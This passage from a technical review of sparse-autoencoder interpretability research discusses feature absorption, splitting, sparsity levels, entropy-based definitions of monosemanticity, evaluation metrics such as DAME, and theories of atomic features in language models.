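Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data, where they knew the true features. They used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength one when present. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent took on the sum of both directions. The other two latents did not change.

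In the formula for pets and dogs, this is the case where s, t and ε are all 1. The "pet" latent's activation becomes zero, the "dog" latent points along pet + dog, and the total activation falls from 2 to 1.41. This reduction on each such input is the same as for the blue square, but absorption needs no additional latents, so it can occur in a dictionary of any size. The merged latent does not increase the error because every dog is a pet in this hierarchy. If some dogs were not pets, it would add "pet" where it did not belong, and the error would rise.

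To measure absorption in language models, the researchers studied first letters, because the correct label is known for every token in the vocabulary. Their prompts gave a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. They recorded the activations at the new word, trained linear probes for the 26 letters on 80% of the words, and tested them on the rest. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. To measure a latent's effect, they set its activation to zero and recorded how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the other letters.

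They applied this to published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and to their own SAEs for two other small models. None of the Gemma SAEs matched the probes. In sparse SAEs, the letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, as the "S" latent misses "short". In SAEs with more latents active at once, the letter latents missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and they concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

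That conclusion is more pessimistic than Peng and colleagues', partly because of the toy data. All strengths in the toy data were exactly one, so the merged latent copied its inputs perfectly, whereas Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary freely. Real features probably lie somewhere in between. The first letter of "short" may well be present at about the same strength whenever the word is, while texts about dogs can vary a good deal in how much they are about pets.

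### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active latents per input, has a correct value, which is the average number of features present per input. They generated data from five features, with two present on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features drifted away from that solution, and each took on a component of the fifth.

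When that feature instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents took on a negative component of it. In language, most topics make most other topics less likely, so the researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

In a repeat of the test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions, so poor training does not explain the mixing. When too few latents can be active to represent every feature present, a latent that includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own recovers part of what is missing. The single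 "pet" latent tilts towards dog and cat for the same reason. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and at a low L0 that comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing. Most features are absent from any given input, so most decoder directions should have almost no overlap with the input's activation, unless the latents are mixtures. They computed this overlap for every latent on a batch of inputs, sorted the values and tracked one about halfway down as L0 changed. On the artificial data, it was lowest when L0 was 11. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below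 100, so the researchers concluded that most are too sparse.

There may be no single correct L0, however. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second, both well below 200. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, but the gap suggests that the best L0 depends on the feature, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect. In one Gemma layer, some latents seemed less mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

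### Which latents can coexist

If no single L0 is right for every latent, it helps to know which latents can occur together at a minimum of the loss. Dorrell finds that when the loss includes the sparsity penalty, a parent feature and its child feature cannot both have their own latents at a minimum.

When ε in the formula for pets and dogs is positive and very small, the reconstruction stays the same and the "pet" latent's activation falls by εt. The "dog" latent's activation has to rise because the vector dog + ε·pet is slightly longer than one, but it rises by only about ε²t/2. For a small enough ε, this rise is smaller than the fall in the "pet" latent's activation. A dictionary with clean latents for both "pet" and "dog" can therefore always lower its loss by moving a little of "pet" into "dog", as long as the pet feature is never vanishingly weak where the dog feature is present.

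Dorrell's condition covers pairs of latents with any angle θ between their decoder directions. We subtract the average from the second latent's activations and scale them so that the lowest value is −1. At a minimum of the loss, −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest of these scaled values on inputs where the first latent is off.

If the first latent is "pet" and the second is "dog", the second is always off when the first is off, so the only value is −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two directions are identical. Independent latents that are usually off pass at any angle, because the second still takes its full range of values when the first is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", pass if their directions are perpendicular, and at any angle if each is off at least half the time.

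Both splitting and absorption turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. A split replaces "pet" with "dog" and "cat". Absorption keeps a "pet" latent, but it fires only on pets without a latent of their own. Dorrell describes absorption as a split in which one of the pieces is "none of the others". If this is right, it matters less whether we call absorption a kind of splitting, as Chanin and colleagues do, or a separate problem.

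Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among the about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 latents, he found no violations on text like the training data. He did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be pairs in which one latent fired only when the other did. The training loss would remove nested latents, so their absence from an SAE is poor evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

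This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, whose theorem has parents and children in the same dictionary, but they assume a different loss, with a fixed limit on the number of active latents and no penalty on their activations. Moving a little of "pet" into "dog" then doesn't reduce the loss, because both latents are still active. It helps only when the "pet" latent's activation reaches zero, so that another latent can be active instead, and if the limit is high, that extra latent helps little. This fits the finding that the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had more active latents. Both analyses are idealised. Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum, and he ignores the limits of a real encoder. Peng and colleagues' theorem requires a number of active latents that nobody knows in advance, although simulations suggest it need not be exact.

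### Splits that come from the network

When a latent splits, the reason the narrow latents appear can differ from the reason the broad one disappears. In the pet example, the "dog" and "cat" latents reflect features the network has, but the loss of the "pet" latent doesn't reflect anything in the network, which still represents pets.

Two tests can help explain why a broad latent has disappeared. The first is to train a linear probe for the broad concept. If the probe works where no broad latent fires, as it did for the first letter of "short", the network still represents the concept and the dictionary has failed to capture it. The second is to retrain the SAE with more active latents. When Peng and colleagues did this, the general "a" latent came back, which suggests that it had disappeared because of the number of active latents rather than because of the network.

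It is harder to show that the narrow latents correspond to features of the network. They often affect the model's predictions differently, as the base64 latents for letters and digits do. This shows that the network treats the cases differently, but not that each case has its own feature. A "blue square" latent would also have different effects from a "blue circle" latent, simply because squares differ from circles.

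A more demanding test would subtract the broader features' directions from the narrow latent's direction and check whether the remainder still affects the model. Subtracting blue and square from blue + square leaves nothing, so that latent is purely a product of the objective. Subtracting pet from pet + dog leaves the dog feature. The test needs reliable directions for the broader features. If the dictionary has lost them, a probe can supply some. Chanin and colleagues did something similar when they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, but they only checked whether the remainder still helped with spelling.

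Even a split that passes this test may leave a choice about how finely to divide a feature. Chanin and colleagues regard separate latents for lowercase and capital L as harmless, because both are easy to identify and the task determines whether one latent or two would be more useful. The network may well represent both the letter and its case. If so, one latent for L and two latents for its forms are both accurate descriptions, at different levels of detail.

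## What it means for a unit to have one meaning

If one latent for L and two latents for its lowercase and capital forms can both describe a network accurately, then "this unit has one meaning" is incomplete in the same way as "Leeds is to the north". It leaves out the list of meanings against which we are counting. The argument for this has four steps:

1. To decide whether a unit has one meaning, we compare the inputs that activate it with a set of concepts. The unit is monosemantic relative to that set if all these inputs fall under one concept, and polysemantic if they fall under several.
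2. We can refine a concept set by dividing its concepts into narrower ones.
3. A refinement can divide the inputs that activate a unit among several of the narrower concepts.
4. The same unit can therefore be monosemantic relative to one concept set and polysemantic relative to a finer one.

We can divide any concept that covers two distinguishable inputs, so we can nearly always make our concepts finer. Whether a finer division gives a particular unit more than one meaning depends on which inputs the unit fires on. The base64 latent in the smallest dictionary fires on every kind of base64, so it has several meanings once we count letters and digits separately. A latent that fires only on letters still has one meaning under that division, but it has two if we also separate capitals from lowercase.

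The next section considers whether one concept set is privileged, perhaps because the network itself uses it. If so, we would know which set to use, but "monosemantic" would still mean monosemantic relative to that set. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, accept this and define monosemanticity for a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". Looser definitions, such as "responds to only one thing", don't specify the set.

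### Entropy as a measure of mixture

Entropy makes the definition exact. Take all the inputs on which a unit fires, and let p₁, …, pₖ be the shares that fall under each of k concepts. The entropy of the concept, given that the unit fires, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

The entropy of a unit's firings across k concepts measures, in bits, how unsure we still are about the concept once we know that the unit has fired. It is zero if every firing falls under one concept, and reaches its maximum of log₂ k when the firings are spread evenly over all k.

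As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a unit fires only on base64, with 60% of its firings on letters, 25% on digits and 15% on strings that encode readable text. (Real concepts can overlap, since a letter may belong to a string that encodes text, but here each firing counts once.) If "base64" is a single concept, the entropy is 0 bits. If the three variants are separate concepts, it is

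0.6 × 0.74 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2.74 ≈ 1.35 bits

At the finer level, the base64 unit has about the same entropy as a unit that fires evenly on two and a half concepts. A unit that fires equally often on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text already has 2 bits of entropy at the coarse level, where the base64 unit has none.

Refining a concept set can never lower a unit's entropy. Let C be the coarse concept and F the fine one, both on inputs where the unit fires. Each fine concept belongs to exactly one coarse concept, so the chain rule for entropy gives

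H(F) = H(C) + H(F | C)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the fine concept left once we know the coarse one, and it cannot be negative. For the base64 unit, the sum is 0 + 1.35. If each topic of the four-topic unit splits into two equally common halves, the unit's entropy rises from 2 bits to 3. The entropy stays the same only if all of a unit's firings under each coarse concept fall under a single fine concept.

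A unit with one meaning at a fine level also has one meaning at every coarser level made by merging concepts, but a unit with one meaning at a coarse level may have several at a finer one. Calling a unit monosemantic is therefore a stronger claim when the concept set is finer, and we can't tell how strong the claim is unless the set is stated.

The entropy also depends on how strongly a latent must activate to count as firing. Bricken and colleagues found that 25% of the tokens that barely activate their Arabic-script latent are in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those that activate it strongly. If the only concepts are "Arabic script" and "everything else", the latent's entropy is 0.81 bits on the weakly activating tokens and 0.14 bits on the strongly activating ones. Dividing "everything else" into more specific concepts could only raise these figures. Strong activations arguably deserve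 more weight because they change the model's predictions more, but whether a latent counts as monosemantic then depends on that weighting too.

### One unit for everything, or one for each input

This definition is so flexible that it should be tested on extreme cases, such as a unit that fires on all text. If the only concept is "text", the unit's entropy is zero and it counts as perfectly monosemantic. With any finer concept set, its entropy is that of text in general, so knowing that it fired doesn't help identify the concept. We could exclude such a unit by measuring how much its firing reduces our uncertainty about the concept. For this unit, the reduction is zero with any concept set.

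At the other extreme, a dictionary can only list the inputs, with a separate unit for each. Every unit then has zero entropy relative to any concept set, however fine, and its firing removes all uncertainty about the concept, so this dictionary scores perfectly on both measures.

The fault appears when we also ask how unsure we are about which unit fired, given the concept. Suppose there are 1,024 equally common inputs, divided evenly among eight concepts, and exactly one unit fires on each input.

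| Dictionary | Uncertainty about the concept, given the unit | Uncertainty about the unit, given the concept |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for all inputs | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| One unit for each concept | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One unit for each input | 0 bits | 7 bits |

Only the dictionary with eight units has zeros in both columns, because we chose eight concepts. If we had chosen a single concept, the dictionary with one unit would have two zeros, and if we had treated each input as its own concept, the dictionary with 1,024 units would have them. The two measures together detect a mismatch between units and concepts, but they don't measure whether the concepts are good. Judging that requires other standards, such as whether a concept applies to unseen inputs, which a concept limited to a single input does not.

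### The objection that polysemantic means "unrelated"

The strongest objection to the relative definition is that it misses the problem that troubled researchers, which was neurons that respond to things with nothing in common. Responding to several things did not trouble them, since nearly any useful unit does that. Bricken and colleagues describe polysemanticity as typically involving "clearly unrelated concepts", and they try to rule it out by showing that a latent fires only in one rare and specific context. On this view, the base64 unit is monosemantic at both levels, and its 1.35 bits measure the breadth of its meaning.

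Entropy doesn't capture this distinction, because it depends on how firings are divided among concepts but not on how similar the concepts are. A unit that fired equally on four varieties of base64 would have 2 bits of entropy at the fine level, the same as the four-topic unit has at the coarse level, but most people would consider only the four-topic unit a problem.

The objection still lets us classify the clearest cases. To give the neuron for cat faces and car fronts a single meaning, we could invent the concept "cat face or car front", but this is just a list of what the neuron responds to. A broader concept, such as "the front of a thing", also covers dogs, buses and houses, so if the neuron ignores those, it fires on only a small part of the concept. No sensible concept set has a concept that closely fits the neuron's firings. The base64 latent does fit a sensible concept, because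 it fires only on base64 and on nearly all of it.

We can call a unit mixed at every level if no single concept in any sensible concept set, coarse or fine, fits it. This definition doesn't depend on choosing one granularity, and it preserves the original reason for training SAEs.

Whether a unit has one meaning depends on which concepts we count as "sensible", and people will disagree about less clear cases. One such case is a neuron that responds to a mixture of languages, whose single meaning might be "text that is not in English". Bricken and colleagues suggest that the languages share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so the network is unlikely to confuse them. Many pairs of unrelated topics also rarely occur together, so if this explanation is right, the shared neuron gives us no reason to treat the languages as one meaning.

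Zhang and Wang try to explain when a unit can acceptably have several readings. Their good example is an image patch showing a dog's ear. An observer might read it as the ear's shape, its colour, its texture or just "ear", but these readings are few and closely connected. Their bad example is the word "Socrates" in the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. A model might be responding to the word itself, a person's name, the subject of a premise, a logical variable or a capital letter at the start of a sentence. They regard these as different kinds of concept rather than variants of one.

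The contrast is intuitive, but it doesn't give us a boundary between one meaning and several. In the blue square example, shape and colour are separate attributes, and a latent that combines them counts as a defect. If shape and colour are close enough to count as one meaning in a dog's ear, we need to explain why they aren't in a square.

The measured relatedness of latents also varies by degree, with no obvious cut-off. Zhang and Wang compared 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent, and another model turned the explanation into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. Latents with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, but it is moderate, so similarity of direction is only a rough guide to similarity of meaning.

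We could build relatedness into the measure itself. Give every pair of concepts a distance between 0 (the same) and 1 (unrelated), and calculate the average distance between the concepts of two firings picked at random:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of concepts and each concept is at distance 0 from itself. If the three base64 variants are 0.1 apart, the base64 unit has a Q of about 0.06. If the four topics are fully unrelated, the other unit has 0.75. Dividing a concept into near-identical variants barely changes Q, so this measure depends much less on granularity than entropy does. But somebody has to supply the distances, and the same judgement about what belongs together now enters there.

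### The "transform" latent

It can be hard to judge whether a latent has one meaning. In one of their smaller dictionaries, with about 4,000 latents, Peng and colleagues found a latent that fires on a list of mathematical transforms, a definition of an electrical transformer and the question "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", which is about the robots in the Transformers films. It also fires on a description of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, in which a man turns into an insect.

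To break the latent down, they rewrote its decoder direction as a combination of directions from their largest dictionary. The main components are five latents, which represent the word "transform", the idea of change, the film franchise, electrical transformers, and sequences of geometric operations such as reflecting a shape and then moving it. The question about autobots activates the franchise latent strongly, the electrical one very weakly, and the other three not at all. A question about a type of steel used in transformer cores mainly activates the electrical latent.

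Peng and colleagues call the original latent polysemantic and describe its ingredients as "loosely related concepts". Both descriptions are reasonable. The latent is mixed if we count by subject, since a power station and a film about robots have little in common. But its ingredients are related in other ways. Mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots all take their names from the same word, and the robots and Kafka's insect both involve a change of form.

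No single description fits the whole latent. "Text that contains 'transform'" leaves out the questions about autobots and steel, neither of which contains the word. "Change" leaves out most of what one would say about an electrical transformer. It is also too broad, since Peng and colleagues found that many inputs that activate the larger dictionary's "change" latent don't activate the original one. We therefore can't list a latent's meanings from its decoder direction alone, because the direction can include "change" even though the latent fires on only part of what that concept covers.

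Relatedness in this case depends on the kind of concept we use, as well as on how fine it is. One concept set could group texts by subject and another by the words they call to mind. Neither set refines the other, so the chain rule doesn't apply, and a unit can be simpler in one set and more mixed in the other. Suppose the five ingredients are equally common. Q is 0.8 if we measure distance by subject and treat them all as unrelated, but it may be close to zero if we measure distance by association with the word.

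The five latents of the larger dictionary look cleaner, and Peng and colleagues describe them as "comparatively monosemantic". But they used that dictionary as the standard for decomposing the smaller one, so its latents count as simple by definition in their analysis. The "change" latent responds both to Kafka's story and to a question about how to change a subscription to Azure, a cloud service. An even larger dictionary might well separate the two.

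### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang try to derive what a dictionary should be like from its use in attribution, which means assigning responsibility for a model's prediction to individual units. An attribution is only informative if people can tell what each unit stands for, so Zhang and Wang want a dictionary of "atomic interpretable units". "Atomic" here means that an explanation uses the unit as a basic part without dividing it, even if it could be divided further.

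They derive five criteria from this. The table gives the usual measure of each, and the last column adds what follows from the argument above if we refine the concept set without changing the dictionary.

| Criterion | Requirement | Usual measure | Effect of refining the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two units stand for the same concept | Similarity of decoder directions | Easier to meet |
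| Completeness | Every concept has a unit | Reconstruction error | Harder to meet |
| Monosemanticity | Each unit stands for one concept | Scores for automatic explanations | Harder to meet |
| No dead units | Every unit is in use | Share of units that never fire | None |
| Per-input sparsity | Few units are active at once | L0 | None |

Sparsity is somewhat different because it concerns how many units are active at once, not how well units match concepts. A dictionary could have a perfect unit for every concept and still activate a thousand of them on one input, which would make the explanation too long to use.

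How well units match concepts depends on the number of units. Zhang and Wang suppose that a layer has some appropriate number of concepts. If there are fewer units than that, some concepts have no unit or some units cover several concepts. If there are more, some units are dead or several units share a concept. Small dictionaries should therefore show a trade-off between completeness and monosemanticity. This trade-off appeared in 246 published SAEs, where the dictionaries that best preserved the model's predictions tended to have less explainable latents. The rank correlation was −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries, which had 4,096 latents.

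The appropriate number of concepts depends on the granularity. If "base64" is one concept, the three latents in the middle dictionary of Bricken and colleagues are redundant, and the single latent in the smallest dictionary is right. If the same dictionaries are judged with letters, digits and encoded text as three concepts, the three latents are right and the single latent is polysemantic. None of the five usual measures in the table requires a stated concept set, so a researcher can report them all without revealing, or even noticing, which of these verdicts the figures support.

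Whether two units are redundant also depends on whether a unit's meaning is defined by what activates it or by what it does. Zhang and Wang describe two latents from a dictionary of 65,536 for Pythia-160M, a small language model. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". On a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, so judged by their inputs they are two concepts. But their decoder directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction separately to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active, such as "The campaign's central". Both directions made the next word "aim" more likely, by nearly the same amount on average.

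Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding and count latents with such similar directions as redundant. A grammarian might prefer to treat articles and possessives separately. The experiment measured the effect on one word that can follow either, so the two latents may still affect other words differently.

### What explanation scores leave out

The usual measure of monosemanticity has two steps. First, a language model called the explainer reads examples on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short explanation of what activates it. Then a second model, the judge, uses only this explanation to predict the latent's activity on new text. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, which can be compared with that of an uninformed guess.

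A good score shows that an explanation is useful but, as Zhang and Wang point out, it doesn't show how many concepts the explanation contains. A judge given the nine-word explanation "Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" could predict the four-topic neuron's firings quite well, so the neuron could score as highly as a latent for base64 alone. A latent that seems to have a single meaning can also score poorly. Bricken and colleagues only understood their third base64 latent after they had decoded the strings, and an explainer that missed what they found would get a poor score.

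The score can also miss a meaning. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the explanation covers only Socrates and the test text is sampled at random, the sample may mention neither. The judge then predicts that the latent never fires, which is correct for the whole sample.

The length of an explanation implicitly sets the granularity, since a longer explanation can list more meanings. When Zhang and Wang raised the word limit in the explainer's instructions from 15 to 60, accuracy in their own test rose from 57.3% to 60.2% across 28 SAEs. This gain is small, although the explainer was already averaging 23 words under the 15-word limit.

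### Testing the most dominant latents

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) is a test that addresses a different weakness. An ordinary average gives every latent the same weight, although a few latents account for much of the activity. In the SAEs examined, which had thousands of latents or more, the ten that fire most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If these ten are hard to interpret, a good average for the others does little to make up for that.

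They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance of latent i = zᵢ / (z₁ + … + zₙ)

They average this over many inputs, rank the latents by the result and divide them into quarters. They test 20 latents from each quarter. For each latent, an explainer reads the 20 text sequences that activate it most strongly and writes an explanation. The judge then uses the explanation to put three other examples, with high, medium and low activation, in order. The score is the share of orderings that are entirely correct, which would be one in six for random guessing.

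Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. Zhang and Wang tested seven SAE designs and found a significant gap in five of them. In BatchTopK SAEs, for example, accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. The other two designs had many latents active at once, and the researchers suspect that this spread the activation too thinly for any latent to be dominant.

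The overall gap is small, at 2.3 percentage points. On six SAEs, it ranged from about 3 to 19 points depending on which of two language models wrote the explanations and which one judged them. The gap also does not appear in all SAEs. In published SAEs for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of larger language models, the most dominant quarter did worse in only 42% to 50% of cases, no more than expected by chance. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, it did worse in 75%.

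A low DAME score also may not mean that a latent has more meanings. On two SAEs where DAME found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, a simpler test that only checked whether a latent fires found almost none. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign that the simpler test misses something, and in a controlled experiment DAME was much better at detecting whether an explanation had the order of strengths right. But a latent can fire on one kind of text with strengths that are hard to explain in a sentence. DAME would then give it a low score even though it has a single meaning.

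To check the result without a judge, the researchers trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts. For each latent, they measured the gap between its activity's strongest and second-strongest correlations with the concepts. This gap was significantly smaller for the most dominant latents in 71 of the SAEs, which suggests that those latents track a single concept less exclusively.

Containment measures how consistently one concept is present when a latent fires. A score of 1 means the concept is always present, and 0 means it is present no more often than usual. Across 210 SAEs, the most dominant latents again did slightly worse, averaging about 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the others. Both ranges are very low, so even with known concepts, the average latent of either kind was far from monosemantic.

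Correlation and containment treat feature splitting differently. Suppose a latent fires on a quarter of the inputs for some rare concept and never on anything else. Its containment is 1, so it counts as perfectly monosemantic by that measure. If we treat the latent and the concept as either on or off, their correlation is only about 0.5, because the latent misses three quarters of the concept. So even with a complete list of true concepts, we would still have to choose how to score a latent that is narrower than any of them.

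Zhang and Wang think that researchers could in principle infer such a list for a real language model from an SAE, but only if the SAE's size were close to the true number of concepts and people could check concepts at its level of detail. They see no reliable way to confirm either condition for a particular SAE. Choosing the right size would require already knowing the concepts that the SAE is meant to find.

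## Whether networks have a level of detail of their own

If a network had its own fixed list of features, we could judge every unit against that list without choosing a granularity ourselves. Researchers disagree about whether such a list exists, and those who think it does disagree about what is on it.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that networks have "true features", which a large enough dictionary would find. On this view, the true features are the most finely split ones. The network stores related features in similar directions, and a small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so one latent covers several. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose would then roughly summarize many true features, such as "the" in topology and "the" in machine learning.

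A rival hypothesis is that the true features are simpler than the latents of a large dictionary. The network might have one feature for the word "the" and another for topology, and the SAE might merge them into a single latent because activating one latent is sparser than activating two, as in the blue squares example. If so, enlarging the dictionary can move its latents further from the true features.

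A network may have no single correct list of features. Several lists might describe it equally well, or it might represent some properties as a continuous range that we can divide as finely as we like.

Split latents tend to have similar decoder directions, but we can't tell from this which view is right. The latents for "the" in topology and "the" in machine learning would have similar directions if the network stored related features close together, or if both latents contained the direction for "the".

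### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (none of its units can be divided into smaller ones). They tested their GPT-2 Small dictionaries for completeness by stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one.

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so a latent from a larger SAE can be added to a smaller SAE's sum. If the smaller SAE lacks what this latent represents, the reconstruction error falls. If the smaller SAE already represents it, the sum includes the same thing twice and the error rises. For example, suppose the activation is one unit of "pet" and the smaller SAE reconstructs it perfectly. Adding a second "pet" latent gives two units and a squared error of 1.

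Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified the larger dictionary's latents by decoder direction. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they compared the dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the 1,536 were novel. Adding novel latents to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its error, and adding all 657 reduced it by almost 10%.

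One of the novel latents fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error rises by only 0.29, so the smaller one is missing something on these inputs in particular.

The other 879 latents each resemble at least one latent in the smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary has only 768, so some of its latents must have more than one counterpart, as we would expect from splitting. Adding these 879 latents tended to increase the error, so the researchers used them to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. By adding the novel latents and swapping in the rest, they moved step by step from the dictionary with 768 latents to one with 12,288. The same method worked on two dictionaries for Gemma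 2 2B, but they had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

A latent can fall below the threshold even if it only combines features that the smaller dictionary represents. A "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with "blue", just enough to count as a match. A latent that combines three perpendicular features equally has a similarity of only 0.58 with each. But adding such a latent would usually increase the error, because it would count all three features twice, so most of the 657 are probably not such combinations.

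Stitching therefore shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. This is weak evidence against a complete list of features, because a dictionary with 768 latents must miss some if the network has more than 768 features. Even if the larger dictionary kept every latent from the smaller one unchanged, at least half of its latents would have no counterpart of their own.

The evidence on uniqueness is mixed. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above the threshold. But Peng and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point learned different latents.

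### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It learned to rebuild the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 parts, using about four for each direction.

This is the experiment mentioned earlier that broke up an "Einstein" latent. A fuller list of its parts is scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby has parts for sports, words that start with R, and Ireland.

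A language model wrote a description of each latent and each part. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, then read the descriptions of one latent's parts and chose which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, which made the test fairly easy. For example, "scientist" and "German" are enough to distinguish a latent for Einstein from one for closing brackets, but not from one for Max Planck.

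The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than chance would give. By a rough calculation, the four best matches among 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would explain about 8% of a random direction. But a "blue square" latent is exactly the sum of its parts, so if every latent were such a combination, the meta-SAE would have left almost nothing unexplained. The other 45% may include something specific to Einstein, or just more parts than the limit of about four allowed. The subtraction test described earlier could help distinguish these possibilities, but the study doesn't include it.

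Some of the parts also look more like associations than ingredients. For example, the latent for the Android operating system has a part for Californian cities. The network may have given Android and Californian cities similar directions because they often appear in the same texts, without building one out of the other.

A comparison with an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents, trained on GPT-2's activations, provides the best evidence that the parts are more than a product of the meta-SAE. Many of the parts closely matched latents in that dictionary. When the researchers replaced each part's direction with that of the most similar latent and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. Broad concepts that seem to disappear from a large dictionary can therefore remain as components of its narrower latents.

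The meta-SAE experiment supports the view that the true features are simpler than the latents of a large dictionary, but it doesn't identify those features. Researchers choose the size and sparsity of a meta-SAE, just as they do for an SAE, and the experiment doesn't show that "scientist" can't be split further. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a set of units that is both complete and atomic, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They also note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

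### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues start by assuming that there is a list of true features, which they call atoms, and ask what we should then expect to see. Their postulate is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents features as directions and adds them together:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input x. Each aᵢ is a unit vector giving an atom's direction, and zᵢ(x) is that atom's nonnegative strength. There are M atoms in total, possibly far more than the number of dimensions, but at most K are present in any one input.

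Under the postulate, there is also no combination of up to 2K directions that comes close to cancelling out, so a representation determines its atoms. If two different sets of K atoms gave the same representation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of up to 2K directions that cancels out completely, contradicting the postulate.

Their first theorem is that the atoms are the only efficient description of the network. Any other dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly, and whose directions also meet the condition on cancelling, must sometimes use at least 2K entries at once if it has fewer than M in total. If it has more than M, it still needs at least K at once.

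They use an analogy to explain why replacing atoms with combinations doesn't help. Suppose we see a tree next to a pavement every day and replace the words "tree" and "pavement" with a single word, "pavementtree". To describe a tree in a field, we now need a second word meaning "without the pavement". The vocabulary is no smaller, and a tree on its own now takes two words to describe instead of one.

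The theorem doesn't cover the blue squares example, where a dictionary of nine combinations needed only one active latent instead of two, because blue and square always had the same strength there. The theorem assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in some possible input, and that their strengths vary enough. For two atoms, the ratio between their strengths must take infinitely many values, so no finite list of combinations can reproduce every input exactly with only one active at a time.

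These are strong assumptions. The theorem doesn't apply to hierarchies, for example, because if every dog is a pet, "dog" never occurs in a set without "pet". It also covers only exact reconstruction, whereas real SAEs approximate, and it doesn't show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could doubt the postulate because the conclusion is so strong.

### What a dictionary that is too small should find

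Nobody knows how many atoms a network has, and any dictionary we can train is probably too small for all of them. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, says that such a dictionary should still find the most common atoms instead of inventing units of its own. It makes four main assumptions:

- Every input contains exactly K atoms, and the dictionary can use K latents at once.
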